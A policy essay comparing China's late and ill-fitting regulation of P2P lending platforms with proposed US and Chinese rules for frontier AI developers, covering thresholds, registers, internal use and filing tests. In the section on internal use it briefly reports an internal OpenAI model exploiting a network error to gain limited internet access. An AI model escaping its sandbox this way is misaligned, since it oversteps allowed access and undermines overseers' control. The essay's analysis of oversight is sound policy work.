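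Early rules can also shrink an industry to a few firms. In November 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the platform Prosper to stop selling loan notes that it had not registered as securities. Registration was slow and expensive, and only Prosper and LendingClub survived, according to Chen, Kavuri and Milne. The regulator had good reason to act, since Prosper eventually wrote off more than a fifth of the loans it had made before 2008. American P2P lending still grew to $27.4 billion by 2018, though institutions had largely replaced individuals as lenders.

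Waiting helps only if regulators learn in the meantime, and the Chinese authorities had no system for doing so. After nine years they wrote rules that treated platforms as pure information intermediaries, though most no longer operated that way. Yang (2024), in *Regulating Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending*, compares China and Britain and concludes that platforms fit neither that category nor the traditional category of financial intermediary, which would mean that the rules defined them incorrectly despite the delay.

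Some useful rules also don't depend on a settled definition of P2P lending. If a custodian bank holds lenders' money, a platform cannot easily run off with it, whether the platform matches loans, guarantees them or makes them. Regulators could have required this in 2012, when there were about 200 platforms. China's experience with mobile payments suggests that early rules would not necessarily have stopped the industry's growth. The Wenzhou bureau told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that the central bank had used regulation to support mobile payments while controlling the risks, and the number of users approached 358 million in 2016.

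Delay also made later rules more disruptive. By 2016 the platforms had 8.76 million borrowers and even more lenders. Many of the lenders had invested because of guarantees that the new rules prohibited, so platforms had to choose between frightening their customers and breaking the law. Almost all the people in the industry interviewed in 2017 and 2018 expected the rules to have a major impact, and one executive called the loan caps "devastating for many P2P vehicles". Chen, Deakin and colleagues conclude that oversight should develop alongside financial innovation, because regulators who fall behind end up taking more drastic action.

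Waiting to regulate was defensible until about 2012 but became much harder to defend in 2013 and 2014, when lending was growing fourfold a year and the number of problem platforms was tripling.

### What Britain did differently

British platforms needed a licence from the start. Until 2014 the Office of Fair Trading, which oversaw consumer credit, issued it. A platform had to pass a basic fitness test, but the office did not supervise it afterwards and relied on information from third parties. The office could fine a firm or revoke its licence, but only the central government could write new rules.

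The government moved regulation of P2P lending to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on 1 April 2014 because of worries about the office's resources and powers. The FCA required platforms to keep clients' money separate from their own and to arrange for another firm to take over their loans if they failed. It also set a low minimum for platforms' financial resources. A platform with £3 billion of loans needed only £1.9 million. In 2019, after three years of work on a stricter regime, the FCA published rules requiring each platform to keep a "resolution manual", a practical plan for winding down.

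The FCA started with modest rules and tightened them as it learned more about the business. This is a practical answer to the worry about regulating too early, because a regulator can correct a rule that proves wrong. British P2P lending kept growing under the new rules, according to figures collected by Chen, Kavuri and Milne.

| Year | China, new P2P lending | Multiple of previous year | Britain, new P2P lending | Multiple of previous year |
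|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $5.5 billion | – | $0.8 billion | – |
| 2014 | $23.8 billion | 4.3 | $2.1 billion | 2.8 |
| 2015 | $97.6 billion | 4.1 | $3.7 billion | 1.7 |
| 2016 | $201.3 billion | 2.1 | $4.8 billion | 1.3 |
| 2017 | $327.8 billion | 1.6 | $6.0 billion | 1.2 |
| 2018 | $207.6 billion | 0.6 | $6.4 billion | 1.1 |

British P2P lending nearly tripled in the year the FCA took over, so fast growth alone does not make licensing impossible. But licensing did not keep every firm in business. Of the 133 British platforms on one list from November 2018, 30 had closed or stopped P2P lending.

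Britain is an imperfect test of what earlier rules would have done in China, because the two markets differed in much more than the date of regulation. In 2014 P2P lending equalled about 0.4 per cent of China's economic output and 0.06 per cent of Britain's. China had 1,575 platforms that year. By the end of 2017, only three British platforms had arranged more than £500 million of loans each, so the FCA could oversee most of the market by watching a few firms. More than half of the money on Britain's two largest platforms came from institutions, which can assess a platform better than most savers and are less likely to protest in the street if it fails. British banks also faced no cap on deposit rates like the one that drove Chinese savers to the platforms.

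China's P2P lending in 2013 was slightly smaller in dollars than Britain's in 2017. If Chinese regulators had acted in 2013, they would have faced a market about the size of the one the FCA later managed to supervise, although China's had some 800 platforms. By 2015, China's market was almost eighteen times as large as it had been in 2013.

### How much an industry can grow during a transition

New rules usually give existing firms a transition period, and a fast-growing industry can be much larger by the end of it. Chinese P2P lending grew about 60-fold between 2013 and 2017. At a constant rate, the market would have multiplied by about 2.8 each year (the fourth root of 60) and doubled roughly every eight months. Rules designed for a market of RMB 100 billion, with 12 months to comply, would then have taken full effect in a market of about RMB 280 billion.

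Growth during a one-year transition could have been above or below the average, depending on when the transition began. Lending would have multiplied by 4.3 in a transition from 2013 to 2014, but by only 1.6 in one from 2016 to 2017. The industry still kept growing after the Interim Measures appeared. Monthly lending peaked ten months later, in June 2017, at RMB 253 billion, about as much as the platforms had lent in all of 2014.

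The 60-fold figure also depends on a low estimate for 2013. Xu and colleagues put that year's lending at RMB 105.8 billion, roughly three times that estimate. From their figure to the RMB 2,805 billion lent in 2017, the industry grew about 27-fold, doubling every ten months. At that rate, a market would still grow about 2.3-fold during a 12-month transition.

### The same calculation for AI

AI laws can leave similar gaps. In Illinois, the audit requirement starts about 18 months after the July 2026 law. The federal bills are further off. Targeted News Service dates the draft text of the SAFE AI Act to 2 December 2026. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced the bill's outline without saying when its duties would begin, and co-sponsor Don Beyer said then that the sponsors were still asking experts for comments. Suppose Congress passed the bill and, as in Illinois, gave developers about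 18 months before the main duties applied.

How far AI would advance in that time is harder to calculate, because capability has no natural unit like the yuan. One can estimate how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks a model can complete, then track how fast that time lengthens. The AI rates in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on the doubling time. The P2P rates come from the two sets of lending figures.

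| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (assumed for AI) | 8 times | 23 times |
| 8 months (P2P lending, 60-fold growth) | 2.8 times | 4.6 times |
| 10 months (P2P lending, 27-fold growth) | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| 12 months (assumed for AI) | 2 times | 2.8 times |

If the length of tasks AI models can do doubles every four months, Congress might write rules for models that can do a day's work, and the rules would first apply to models that can do about a month's work. If it doubles every 12 months, the rules would first apply to models that can do about three days' work. Evaluators could probably adapt their tests to the smaller change, but might need new tests for the larger one.

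Task length leaves out most of what a safety regulator needs to know. A model might handle much longer accounting tasks and be no better at designing a weapon, or it might cross a dangerous threshold in hacking after a small general improvement. Task length also does not measure how often the model fails, how well its safeguards work or how many people use it. Lending volume was a better guide to the damage that P2P platforms could do, because people could lose all the money they lent.

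### Whether the timing failure could happen again

US officials are less likely to be as uninformed about AI as the CBRC was about P2P lending in 2015, because California has reporting rules and the federal government assesses some models before release. Those assessments are largely voluntary, however, so officials could know much less about the technology if developers stopped cooperating. The US government also reacted quickly. It had a voluntary framework ready about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, whereas Chinese regulators took more than two years after the first wave of P2P failures to issue binding rules.

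The state can more safely rely on closing things down later with some AI models than it could with P2P lending. When the June export controls took two Anthropic models off the market, customers who depended on them lost a service, but no one lost any savings. Such disruption will grow as more businesses rely on AI. For models whose weights are public, however, delay could do the kind of damage it did in China, because the regulator could not undo any release made while it waited.

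The lesson of China's late regulation therefore partly applies to AI. Congress has less reason than the Chinese authorities had to fear that a short delay will leave it with an industry it cannot safely restrain. But it still has good reason to avoid a long gap before any duty applies to dangerous or irreversible releases. Congress could bring the SAFE AI Act's emergency power into force immediately and give developers longer to prepare for audits and detailed standards. Britain's experience suggests that the first standards could be simple if the regulator has the power and staff to revise them.

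## What the platforms were registered as and what they did

The Interim Measures of August 2016 set detailed rules for information intermediaries, but few platforms operated as one. Most guaranteed their loans, and many collected savers' money before finding borrowers.

### What the rules allowed

The China Banking Regulatory Commission's Interim Measures barred platforms from taking deposits or otherwise collecting lenders' money, directly or indirectly. Platforms also could not provide "credit enhancement", meaning anything that makes a loan safer for the lender, such as a guarantee of principal or interest. They could not lend their own money, raise funds for themselves or split long loans into short ones, and the rules limited how much each borrower could owe.

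| Borrower | Limit on one platform | Limit across all platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | RMB 200,000 | RMB 1 million |
| Company or other organisation | RMB 1 million | RMB 5 million |

The caps were meant to keep P2P loans small and widely spread, as a supplement to bank lending. According to the law firm Guantao's *《网络借贷信息中介机构业务活动管理暂行办法》解读*, they were also in line with the thresholds for opening a criminal case for illegally taking deposits from the public. A fintech executive in Shenzhen doubted that a loan's size was a good measure of its risk, since the same sum means different things in a big city and in Inner Mongolia. The limit on a person's total borrowing across platforms was hard to apply because a platform could not easily see what a borrower owed elsewhere. Chen, Deakin and colleagues report that some people borrowed from one platform to repay another.

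The rules were equally unrealistic about lenders. Guantao notes that lenders were supposed to be able to recognise risk and have experience of investments that did not guarantee their capital, although guarantees had attracted many lenders in the first place.

Regulators had foreseen at least part of this problem. In 2014 Wang Yanxiu, who headed the banking regulator's innovation department, said that platforms should not guarantee investments themselves and should have a bank or other third party hold the money. Zheng and Liu (2014), in *谁踩了P2P红线？*, report that one industry insider expected most platforms to fall short of such rules and 90 per cent to close. So the 2016 definition was probably meant to change the industry rather than describe it. That can work if breaking the rules has serious consequences. But Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Government Affiliation and Peer-To-Peer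 Lending Platforms in China*, point out that the regulator did not clearly state the penalties, so platforms risked little by breaking the rules.

Platforms also had many ways to offer a guarantee under another name. Shanghai's checklist for inspectors, *上海市网络借贷信息中介机构合规审核与整改验收工作指引表* (2017), covers several of them. A platform might advertise a reserve fund for bad loans, which the checklist treats as a disguised guarantee. It might also have a major shareholder or a director's relative promise repayment, or secretly agree to cover an outside guarantor's losses. But a licensed guarantee company or insurer could lawfully cover the same loan, even if it belonged to the platform's owners, as long as the platform disclosed the connection, so few savers could have told which promises were lawful.

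### How a guarantee gave a platform a bank's risks

A hypothetical platform has RMB 5 million of its own money. It collects RMB 100 million from savers, promises them 10 per cent, and lends the money for a year at 20 per cent, the two rates a Shenzhen executive used in an example for Chen, Deakin and colleagues. Running the business costs RMB 5 million, payable at the end of the year. This is the platform's balance sheet, in millions of RMB, on the day it must repay the savers, assuming that borrowers who default repay nothing.

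| | No defaults | 5% default | 20% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from borrowers | 120 | 114 | 96 |
| Platform's own money | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total assets** | **125** | **119** | **101** |
| Owed to lenders | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Running costs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Left for the owners** | **10** | **4** | **−14** |

The platform's margin, after costs, is RMB 5 million. If 5 per cent of borrowers default, it loses RMB 6 million of expected payments and has to use some of its own money. At a default rate of just over 8 per cent, its own money is gone. At 20 per cent, close to what the American platform Prosper lost on its early loans, it has RMB 96 million left after costs to pay lenders who expect RMB 110 million.

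Banks face this risk too, so regulators make them hold capital. The law treated platforms as information providers, so it didn't require them to hold any. A lawyer in Shenzhen told Chen, Deakin and colleagues in January 2018 that there was still no minimum capital requirement, which made it hard to filter out badly run firms.

A platform could also fail before its borrowers defaulted. Some sold products that let savers withdraw at any time, although the money was out on loan for months. If savers in the example asked in March to withdraw RMB 30 million, the platform would have RMB 5 million in cash and would have to wait nine months for the rest. Savers who suspected this had good reason to withdraw before others did. Huang describes how a few defaults could empty a platform's reserve fund and start something like a bank run. P2P platforms could not borrow from the central bank in a run,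 as banks can, and had no deposit insurance to give savers less reason to panic.

Outside guarantors shifted the risk of default but did not remove it. Of the 100 platforms with the most outstanding loans, 78 used credit guarantee companies, many of which shut down after defaults. When a guarantor failed, the platforms and lenders that relied on it were exposed to losses at the same time.

### Why so many platforms offered guarantees

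The economists Gu, Gui and Huang built a mathematical model to explain why guarantees spread. In the model, each platform chooses to be either an information intermediary, which earns a fixed fee for every match and takes no risk, or a guarantor, which collects lenders' money, lends it out and owes repayment even if borrowers default. The regulator has enough staff to monitor only some guarantors. Those it monitors make real loans and repay lenders if they are solvent, while the rest steal the money.

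The choice depends on how many platforms there are. Suppose matching earns a fee of RMB 3 for every RMB 100 lent, and a monitored guarantor loses RMB 20 on the same amount to defaults. If the regulator can monitor 100 platforms and only 100 exist, a guarantor always loses money, so every platform prefers the fee. With 200 platforms, a guarantor has an even chance of escaping monitoring and keeping RMB 100. Otherwise it loses RMB 20, so its average gain is RMB 40. With these numbers, guaranteeing becomes more profitable than matching at about 124 platforms.

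In the full model, adding platforms also affects borrowers. Each platform has fewer lenders, so a borrower gains less from applying but pays the same fee. Only borrowers with good projects still apply, which makes a guarantee cheaper to honour, so the switch happens earlier.

Naive investors make it happen even earlier. In the model, they believe a platform will always keep its promise, and they refuse to lend without one, so an honest intermediary loses their business to its rivals.

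Huang gives two reasons to doubt that better information would solve the problem. If disclosure rules cover only some platforms, naive investors may move to the others because those appear safer. And if a warning persuades people to stop lending to guarantors, the guarantors get less new business and are more likely to fail, which hurts their existing lenders. Platforms may also slant what they disclose. *Competition and distortion* finds, in a separate model, that a platform facing a strong threat from new entrants can gain by slanting its information towards what investors already believe.

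The main evidence for Gu, Gui and Huang's model is that it fits the order of events. Until 2012, Paipaidai and a few others worked as information intermediaries. The number of platforms then rose from about 200 to more than 2,500 in three years, and guarantees spread to almost all of them. Even Paipaidai later reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had reserve funds for investors. Jiang and colleagues also attribute the change to fierce competition. But the timing alone is not enough to distinguish competition from other causes, such as poor credit records and savers' expectation that the state would rescue them.

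Other research supports parts of the model. *Factors affecting platform default risk in online peer-to-peer (P2P) lending business* (Yoon, Li and Feng, 2019) found in Chinese data that severe competition made platforms behave more riskily. But the platforms did so by accepting riskier borrowers, whereas in the model more competition leaves each guarantor with better borrowers. Jiang and colleagues found that platforms that falsely claimed to have a state-owned company behind them attracted significantly more investors than otherwise similar private platforms, until the truth came out. Investors clearly wanted protection and could not check whether it was real, though a false claim can fool careful investors as well as naive ones.

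The model's least realistic assumption is that every unmonitored guarantor steals the money. Owners absconded in about a fifth of the exits that Huang counts, and Chen, Deakin and colleagues found that platforms commonly repaid investors' losses even when they had no legal duty to. Many owners seem to have meant to keep their promises but run out of money. But the criminologists Li Huang and Henry Pontell identify fraud as a main contributor to the crash, and Jiang and colleagues attribute 40 per cent of platform closures to it. Insolvency and fraud are compatible explanations, because guarantees could ruin an honest platform and help a dishonest one attract money.

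### What people in the industry said

Interviews that Chen, Deakin and colleagues held in 2017 and 2018 suggest that people in the industry knew the legal category did not fit. One Shenzhen executive said that any business earning money purely as an information intermediary was "doomed". He said the firms that arranged the loans took the profit from the difference in interest rates, and investors still blamed the platform when borrowers defaulted.

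The same executive said that a well-known platform had more than 10,000 employees looking for customers in the street. It lent to thousands of people at about 30 per cent interest, combined the debts into investment products and sold these to savers at a return of about 10 per cent. The company called itself an intermediary, but he considered it "a big creditor".

Nobody could be sure who had lent to whom, or on what terms, a problem Chen, Deakin and colleagues call "transactional ambiguity". A saver might have a contract with the borrower, the platform or an outside guarantor, and would find out which only after a default. The ambiguity let platforms avoid the rules on taking deposits.

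The 2016 rules did not quickly confine platforms to the role of information intermediary. A year after the rules appeared, a risk expert in Hangzhou said that platforms were giving up the model in which customers chose their borrowers and were "becoming more like banks themselves". In August 2018, regulators were still sending out a list of 108 questions intended to confine platforms to that role.

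### Whether AI laws define the wrong thing

AI laws mostly avoid this mistake because they identify developers by things an official can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model or the company's revenue, rather than assigning them a business model. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, combined computing power with revenue and spending.

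| Category | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each model it deploys; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; file ownership details; report on internal use |
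| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Submit to continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

These tests fit today's biggest developers well. A company that trains a model above the threshold has to comply whatever it calls itself, and it cannot avoid the rules by splitting itself up, because the bill also counts its affiliates' revenue and spending. The definitions work less well in three other cases.

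A developer might train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and use it only for its own research. Such a model can cause trouble without being released. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network error to gain limited internet access, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. The July text defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the developer would not have to publish a report on this model. But a large developer's safety framework would have to cover the decision to use it internally, and the developer would normally have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks every three months. Independent verification organisations would examine internal use at very large developers.

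California's SB 53 also requires large developers to report to the state on the risks of internal use. Among the other federal bills, the draft SAFE AI Act covers internal use, but the MONITOR Act's approval requirement does not.

The revenue test leaves a gap even in the July text. A start-up could raise $3 billion, spend it all on a powerful model and sell nothing. It would meet the spending threshold for a large developer but not the revenue threshold, so it would have to report serious incidents but would not need a safety framework, an auditor or regular reports on internal use. New York's revenue threshold would exclude it too. A company that keeps its model to itself is especially likely to have little revenue, so the test tends to miss the companies whose models officials have the fewest other ways to learn about.

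Suppose a company has published the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and another firm, with ten people, retrains it slightly, using a thousandth as much computing power. The July text counts the original training together with later changes, so the adapted model is a frontier model. It is less clear whether the small firm has "trained" it. If it has, it must publish a safety report before release and faces penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. If it hasn't, it could remove the model's safeguards without having to report on the result. Congress could reduce the problems with both readings by basing the small firm's duties on what it changed. A firm that taught the model to write legal letters would then have little to do, while one that removed the model's refusals to help with weapons would have to test it again.

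Computing power is a convenient test because a developer knows roughly how much a model will use before training starts. But better methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ in two years and then fall below the American threshold. The halving time is an assumption, and a slower rate would only delay the problem. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover such a model for longer, but it would also cover more harmless ones.

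The July text would make this harder to correct because it would let the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if training runs above 10²⁶ operations become common and most of the resulting models are harmless. But if a dangerous model appeared below the thresholds, the under secretary would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

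The Chinese regulators' definition did not fit most of the industry on the day it took effect. The AI definitions fit the main case, but they could become less accurate as training gets cheaper and companies find new ways to use their models. This is a smaller error, and lawmakers can plan for it. They could let the regulator lower a threshold as well as raise it, and regulate a particular model if tests show that it has dangerous abilities. They could also apply the duties on internal use to any developer that spends above a set amount, whatever its revenue.

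Proposals to ban a type of AI research come closer to repeating China's mistake. Some would pause "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. Lorica asks whether a developer would break such a rule by using a coding agent to improve its training software, or by letting an agent run experiments and choose the best results. If the ban covered such ordinary work, developers would have a strong incentive to describe it as something else, as Chinese platforms did with their guarantees.

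## Why registration of the platforms failed

There is no good evidence that any Chinese P2P platform completed registration in the three years between the Interim Measures of August 2016 and the closure policy of November 2019. As written, the rules made registration a platform's easiest duty, because the local financial office had to accept any complete set of documents.

### One platform's route through the process

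An imaginary Shanghai platform that opened in 2014 and wanted to register in early 2018 would have had to follow both the Interim Measures and the registration guidance that the banking regulator and two other agencies issued in late 2016. On 13 December 2017 the Office for Special Rectification on Online Lending Risk, which ran the national clean-up of the industry, ordered every platform to complete filing and registration by the end of June 2018 (Li, Li and Chang, *Bring the shadow to the light*). Local offices were to register their main platforms by the end of April and the rest over the next two months.

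Under the 2016 guidance, a new platform only had to submit documents, such as its business licence, the names of its shareholders and managers, and its web address. A platform that was already trading also had to satisfy inspectors. If they found faults, the local office could accept the application only after the platform had corrected them and officials had confirmed the corrections. The office then had at most 50 working days to register the platform. That limit did not cover the inspections and corrections, so a platform could wait indefinitely if officials kept finding faults.

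The Shanghai platform was supposed to get a filing certificate first, then apply for its telecommunications permit and sign a contract with a custodian bank. The banking regulator's custody rules of February 2017 set the same order. But the December notice required a platform to have a custody contract before it could register.

| Step | What the platform needed first |
|---|---|
| Pass the inspection | Corrected business practices and a custody contract |
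| File with the local financial office | A passed inspection |
| Get the telecommunications permit | A filing certificate |
| Sign the custody contract | A filing certificate and a telecommunications permit |

Read literally, these rules made it impossible for a platform to register, because it needed a bank contract to pass the inspection and had to meet every other requirement, including the inspection, to get the contract. In practice many banks signed contracts with unregistered platforms, so the circular requirement delayed firms but didn't stop them all. The December notice also recognised only banks that had passed a national test of their custody systems. A platform whose bank failed the test had to find another one and move its customers' accounts, possibly in the middle of its inspection.

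Newer platforms were worse off. The notice directed local offices, in principle, not to register any platform founded after the Interim Measures came out, so almost no one could use the simple procedure for new platforms. A firm that opened in September 2016 and filed complete papers within ten working days, as the Measures required, was shut out 15 months later.

### How the requirements differed between cities

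Each local office wrote its own requirements. Beijing's inspectors used a checklist of 148 points, and Shanghai's used one of 168. Shanghai also proposed requiring a platform's custodian bank to have a presence in the city. Shenzhen involved seven departments in the process and required 20 per cent of a platform's staff to work in information technology.

Some of these requirements had little to do with whether lenders would get their money back. Under Shenzhen's staffing rule, a platform with 100 employees needed 20 technical staff, while one that employed 10,000 people to find customers in the street needed 2,000. The rule might have helped officials distinguish an internet company from a loan shop with a website, but it couldn't help them estimate how many borrowers would repay.

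The differences between cities' inspections mattered more than they would have for a local business, because a platform registered in one city could take savings from anywhere in China. A saver in Chengdu choosing between a Shenzhen platform and a Shanghai one would have been comparing the results of two different inspections.

The work was also enormous. An office with 300 platforms in its city would have had to register more than two every working day to meet the June deadline. With a checklist as long as Shanghai's, its inspectors would have had to check some 50,000 points in six and a half months. A shortage of staff could explain why an office finished only part of the work, but not why offices failed to register even a few of the best platforms.

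After the deadline passed, the national authorities sent out their list of 108 questions and ordered another round of checks. Platforms had to examine themselves, then be reviewed by an industry association and finally by local officials, all by the end of 2018. A Shanghai platform that had spent the spring correcting its faults under the city's 168 points now had to show that it met a different list.

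### The trial plan of 2019

The plan that leaked in April 2019 would have replaced registration of the whole industry with a trial for a limited number of platforms. A platform would have needed paid-up capital of at least RMB 50 million to operate in a single province, and at least RMB 500 million to operate nationwide. It would also have had to set aside money to cover general risks and to compensate lenders.

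These conditions made registration in effect a demanding licence. A true information intermediary has little need of capital or a fund to compensate lenders, so by asking for both, officials implicitly accepted that platforms carried the risk of default. The average platform of mid-2014 would have had under 5 per cent of the national minimum for capital.

The authorities never put the plan into effect. In October 2019 Hunan province's financial regulator announced that none of the 24 platforms it had examined had passed, and banned all their P2P business. The national closure policy followed a month later. For platforms that wanted to become small-loan companies, it kept the trial plan's regional capital requirement and doubled the national one. A platform that had raised enough capital for the trial could therefore use the money only to leave P2P lending, and if it operated nationwide, it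 might have to raise as much again.

### Why officials registered no one

None of the dozens of local offices registered a platform, which suggests that officials everywhere had a reason to hold back. The criteria help to explain the delays. The checklists were detailed but kept changing, and officials did not have to register a platform that passed one. If this were the whole explanation, though, some offices would have read the criteria generously and registered a few platforms.

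Officials may have feared blame for registering a platform that later failed, since they would have had to explain the decision to its lenders and to their superiors. Asking for another document carried no such risk. The risk grew with the number of approvals. Li and colleagues report that more than 10 per cent of operating platforms turned out to be problematic around the June 2018 deadline. If an official had registered 20 platforms, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail was about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). Even if careful inspection had cut the risk for each platform to one in fifty, the chance of at least one failure would still have been about one in three.

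To address this worry, the Interim Measures and the 2016 guidance both stated that registration was not an endorsement of a platform. But savers would probably have treated it as one, since even false claims of state backing had reassured them. When Ezubao failed, its investors protested at government offices even though no regulator had approved the company. A disclaimer would probably not have protected an official whose office had put a platform on a public list.

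Tuandai shows the risk local officials faced in registering a platform. It was the fifteenth-largest platform by outstanding loans at the end of 2018, but it collapsed in 2019, and its managers pleaded guilty to raising money illegally through fake projects. If its local office had registered it by the June 2018 deadline, officials would have had to defend that decision within about a year.

This evidence concerns officials' incentives and includes no account from an official of refusing a platform out of fear, so fear as the explanation remains an inference. It fits the pattern of events better than unclear criteria do, because officials in every city had the same incentive.

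The third possibility is that the central government had decided not to register any platforms. There is good evidence that it moved in that direction from late 2018. Under a policy that Li and colleagues date to 19 December 2018, officials gradually directed platforms to become small-loan companies or stop operating. But a decision to register no platforms is a less plausible explanation for the missed deadline six months earlier. A government that had already decided this would have had little reason to send out 108 questions in August 2018 and organise three rounds of checks. The trial plan also suggests that some officials still hoped to register a few platforms in early 2019.

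These causes most likely worked together. Changing criteria slowed the work before June 2018, and fear of blame made officials unwilling to approve anyone. As more platforms failed, approval looked even riskier, and the central government eventually refused registration after a long delay that left firms without an answer. Chen, Deakin and colleagues suggest that uncertainty created by the new rules may even have encouraged borrowers to default, hoping that platforms would be unable to sue them.

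### Whether the conditions favoured sound platforms or large ones

No platform completed registration, so we cannot compare those that passed with those that failed, but we can ask which platforms the conditions would have favoured.

Long inspections cost a large platform less, relative to its income, than a small one. Suppose lawyers, new software and a custody contract cost RMB 2 million. A platform that arranges RMB 100 million of loans a year at a fee of 3 per cent earns RMB 3 million and would spend two-thirds of it on registering. A platform that arranges RMB 10 billion at the same fee earns RMB 300 million and would spend less than 1 per cent of it.

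A fixed capital requirement has a similar bias. For example, a national platform with RMB 500 million of capital might guarantee RMB 20 billion of loans. If 5 per cent of the loans defaulted and it recovered nothing, it would lose RMB 1 billion, twice its capital. At the same default rate, a provincial platform with RMB 40 million of capital and RMB 200 million of guaranteed loans would lose RMB 10 million, a quarter of its capital. The 2019 plan's capital test would have admitted the national platform and rejected the provincial one. The plan also required reserves that rose with the amount a platform lent, which would have corrected some of this bias.

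Research conflicts on whether large platforms failed less often, so it is unclear whether size was a useful sign of soundness. Li and colleagues cite one study that found large platforms less prone to bankruptcy and another that found no significant link. A third, theoretical paper suggests that small platforms have to control risk better to compete with rivals that savers expect the state to rescue.

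Investors behaved as if larger platforms were safer. Li and colleagues used weekly data from December 2017 to December 2018 to compare the 30 largest platforms with the rest before and after the registration deadline. The number of investors fell by 47 per cent at the top 30 and by 73 per cent at smaller platforms. They attribute the difference to a belief that the government would not let a large platform collapse. That belief can make a platform safer for a while because fewer investors leave, but it does not improve the platform's loans.

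Registration required platforms to have a custodian bank, but in the same comparison, having one made no measurable difference to whether investors stayed once the panic began. Neither did third-party guarantees or venture capital backing. The custody requirement was still a sensible protection against theft.

For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to approve developers for having large compliance departments. A company with 200 safety staff can produce more paperwork than one with ten, whether or not its model is safer. Officials have to test a model to know how it behaves.

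### China's filing system for generative AI

China has since used record-filing for AI, with a very different result. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before offering the public a generative AI service, such as a chatbot, that could influence public opinion. Companies apply to the provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and its national office makes the final decision.

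The system works as a licence. Firms that had finished their products waited for an official answer. Baidu had been testing its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with a limited group of users since March 2023, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, when officials cleared the first group of companies.

But officials do approve AI services. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 that had completed the national filing by the end of 2024, including 238 that year. Another 105 applications built on already filed models went through a lighter local registration in 2024. The first approvals came 16 days after the AI rules took effect, whereas the P2P rules had produced no working register after three years.

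Record-filing can work even when Chinese officials use it as a licence. It may have worked for chatbots because the national regulator decides, so companies do not depend on dozens of local offices that each fear being the first to approve, and because the criteria are easier to test. A technical document of February 2024 called for a sample of at least 1,000 questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of them. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. An engineer can run these tests before applying and have a fair idea of the result.

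The last difference is political support. China's leaders wanted a domestic AI industry in 2023, while by 2018 they had good reason to want a smaller P2P industry. An official who approved a chatbot was helping with a national goal, and if the chatbot gave a forbidden answer, its developer could correct it the same day, whereas lenders' savings were much harder to restore. Chatbots had clear criteria, central decisions and political support, and P2P lending after 2017 largely lacked all three, so the comparison can't separate the effect of political support from the effects of the other two.

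A high number of approvals also doesn't show that the system catches dangerous models, because the tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, including on politically sensitive subjects. A model could refuse every forbidden question in the sample and still be very good at breaking into computers. Measurable criteria let officials reach a decision, but the officials may still be measuring the wrong thing.

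### What the American registers would contain

The proposed federal register is closer to a list than a licence. Under the July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The registration details may change, because Representative Trahan published a summary of her revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

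In the July statement, a developer would give only its names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owned 5 per cent or more, or had done so at any time in the previous five years. A listed company would name only owners of 50 per cent or more, although other American rules already make many smaller stakes in listed companies public.

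The developer would renew the statement every year, or sooner if the details changed or it transferred ownership of a model, and would pay a fee to cover the cost of the register. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the register public. The bill's text requires the department to publish a list of the developers that have filed, but doesn't clearly require it to publish who owns them, so the public might not have the ownership information that officials would.

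The most important difference from China is that the developer's duty ends when it files. No official has to accept the statement, inspect the company or issue a certificate, and nothing in the registration provision expressly lets anyone refuse a filing. Officials who receive a complete form can't be blamed for approving the developer, because they haven't approved anything. One small risk is that the department can decide the form of the statement. If it kept adding questions or treated statements as incomplete, it could turn registration into a permission requirement, much as Shanghai did with its checklist. Congress could prevent this by making a statement valid as soon as the department receives it.

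The penalty for not registering is modest for companies of this size. At $10,000 a day, a developer would owe $3.65 million a year. A developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year, so the fine would be at most about 1 per cent of its average annual AI spending. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order it to comply, which would probably matter more.

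The register would leave out developers that train frontier models but fall below the thresholds for revenue and spending. Including them would impose little burden, since the form requires only information that a small company could easily provide.

New York has opened its own register ahead of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The July federal bill would have displaced much of that act, and Representative Trahan's office listed the act among the bill's targets. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, so a company may have to register with both the state and Washington. That would be a small nuisance as long as both registers only collect information. If each office could refuse a company on its own criteria, developers would face the same problem P2P platforms had with different cities.

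### Where the federal bill does create a licence

Another part of the FRONTIER Act would be a harder test of whether officials are willing to approve anyone. Under the July text, the Commerce Department would license the independent verification organisations that assess the largest developers. Before granting a licence, the under secretary for AI security would have to find that "every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels of risk reduction.

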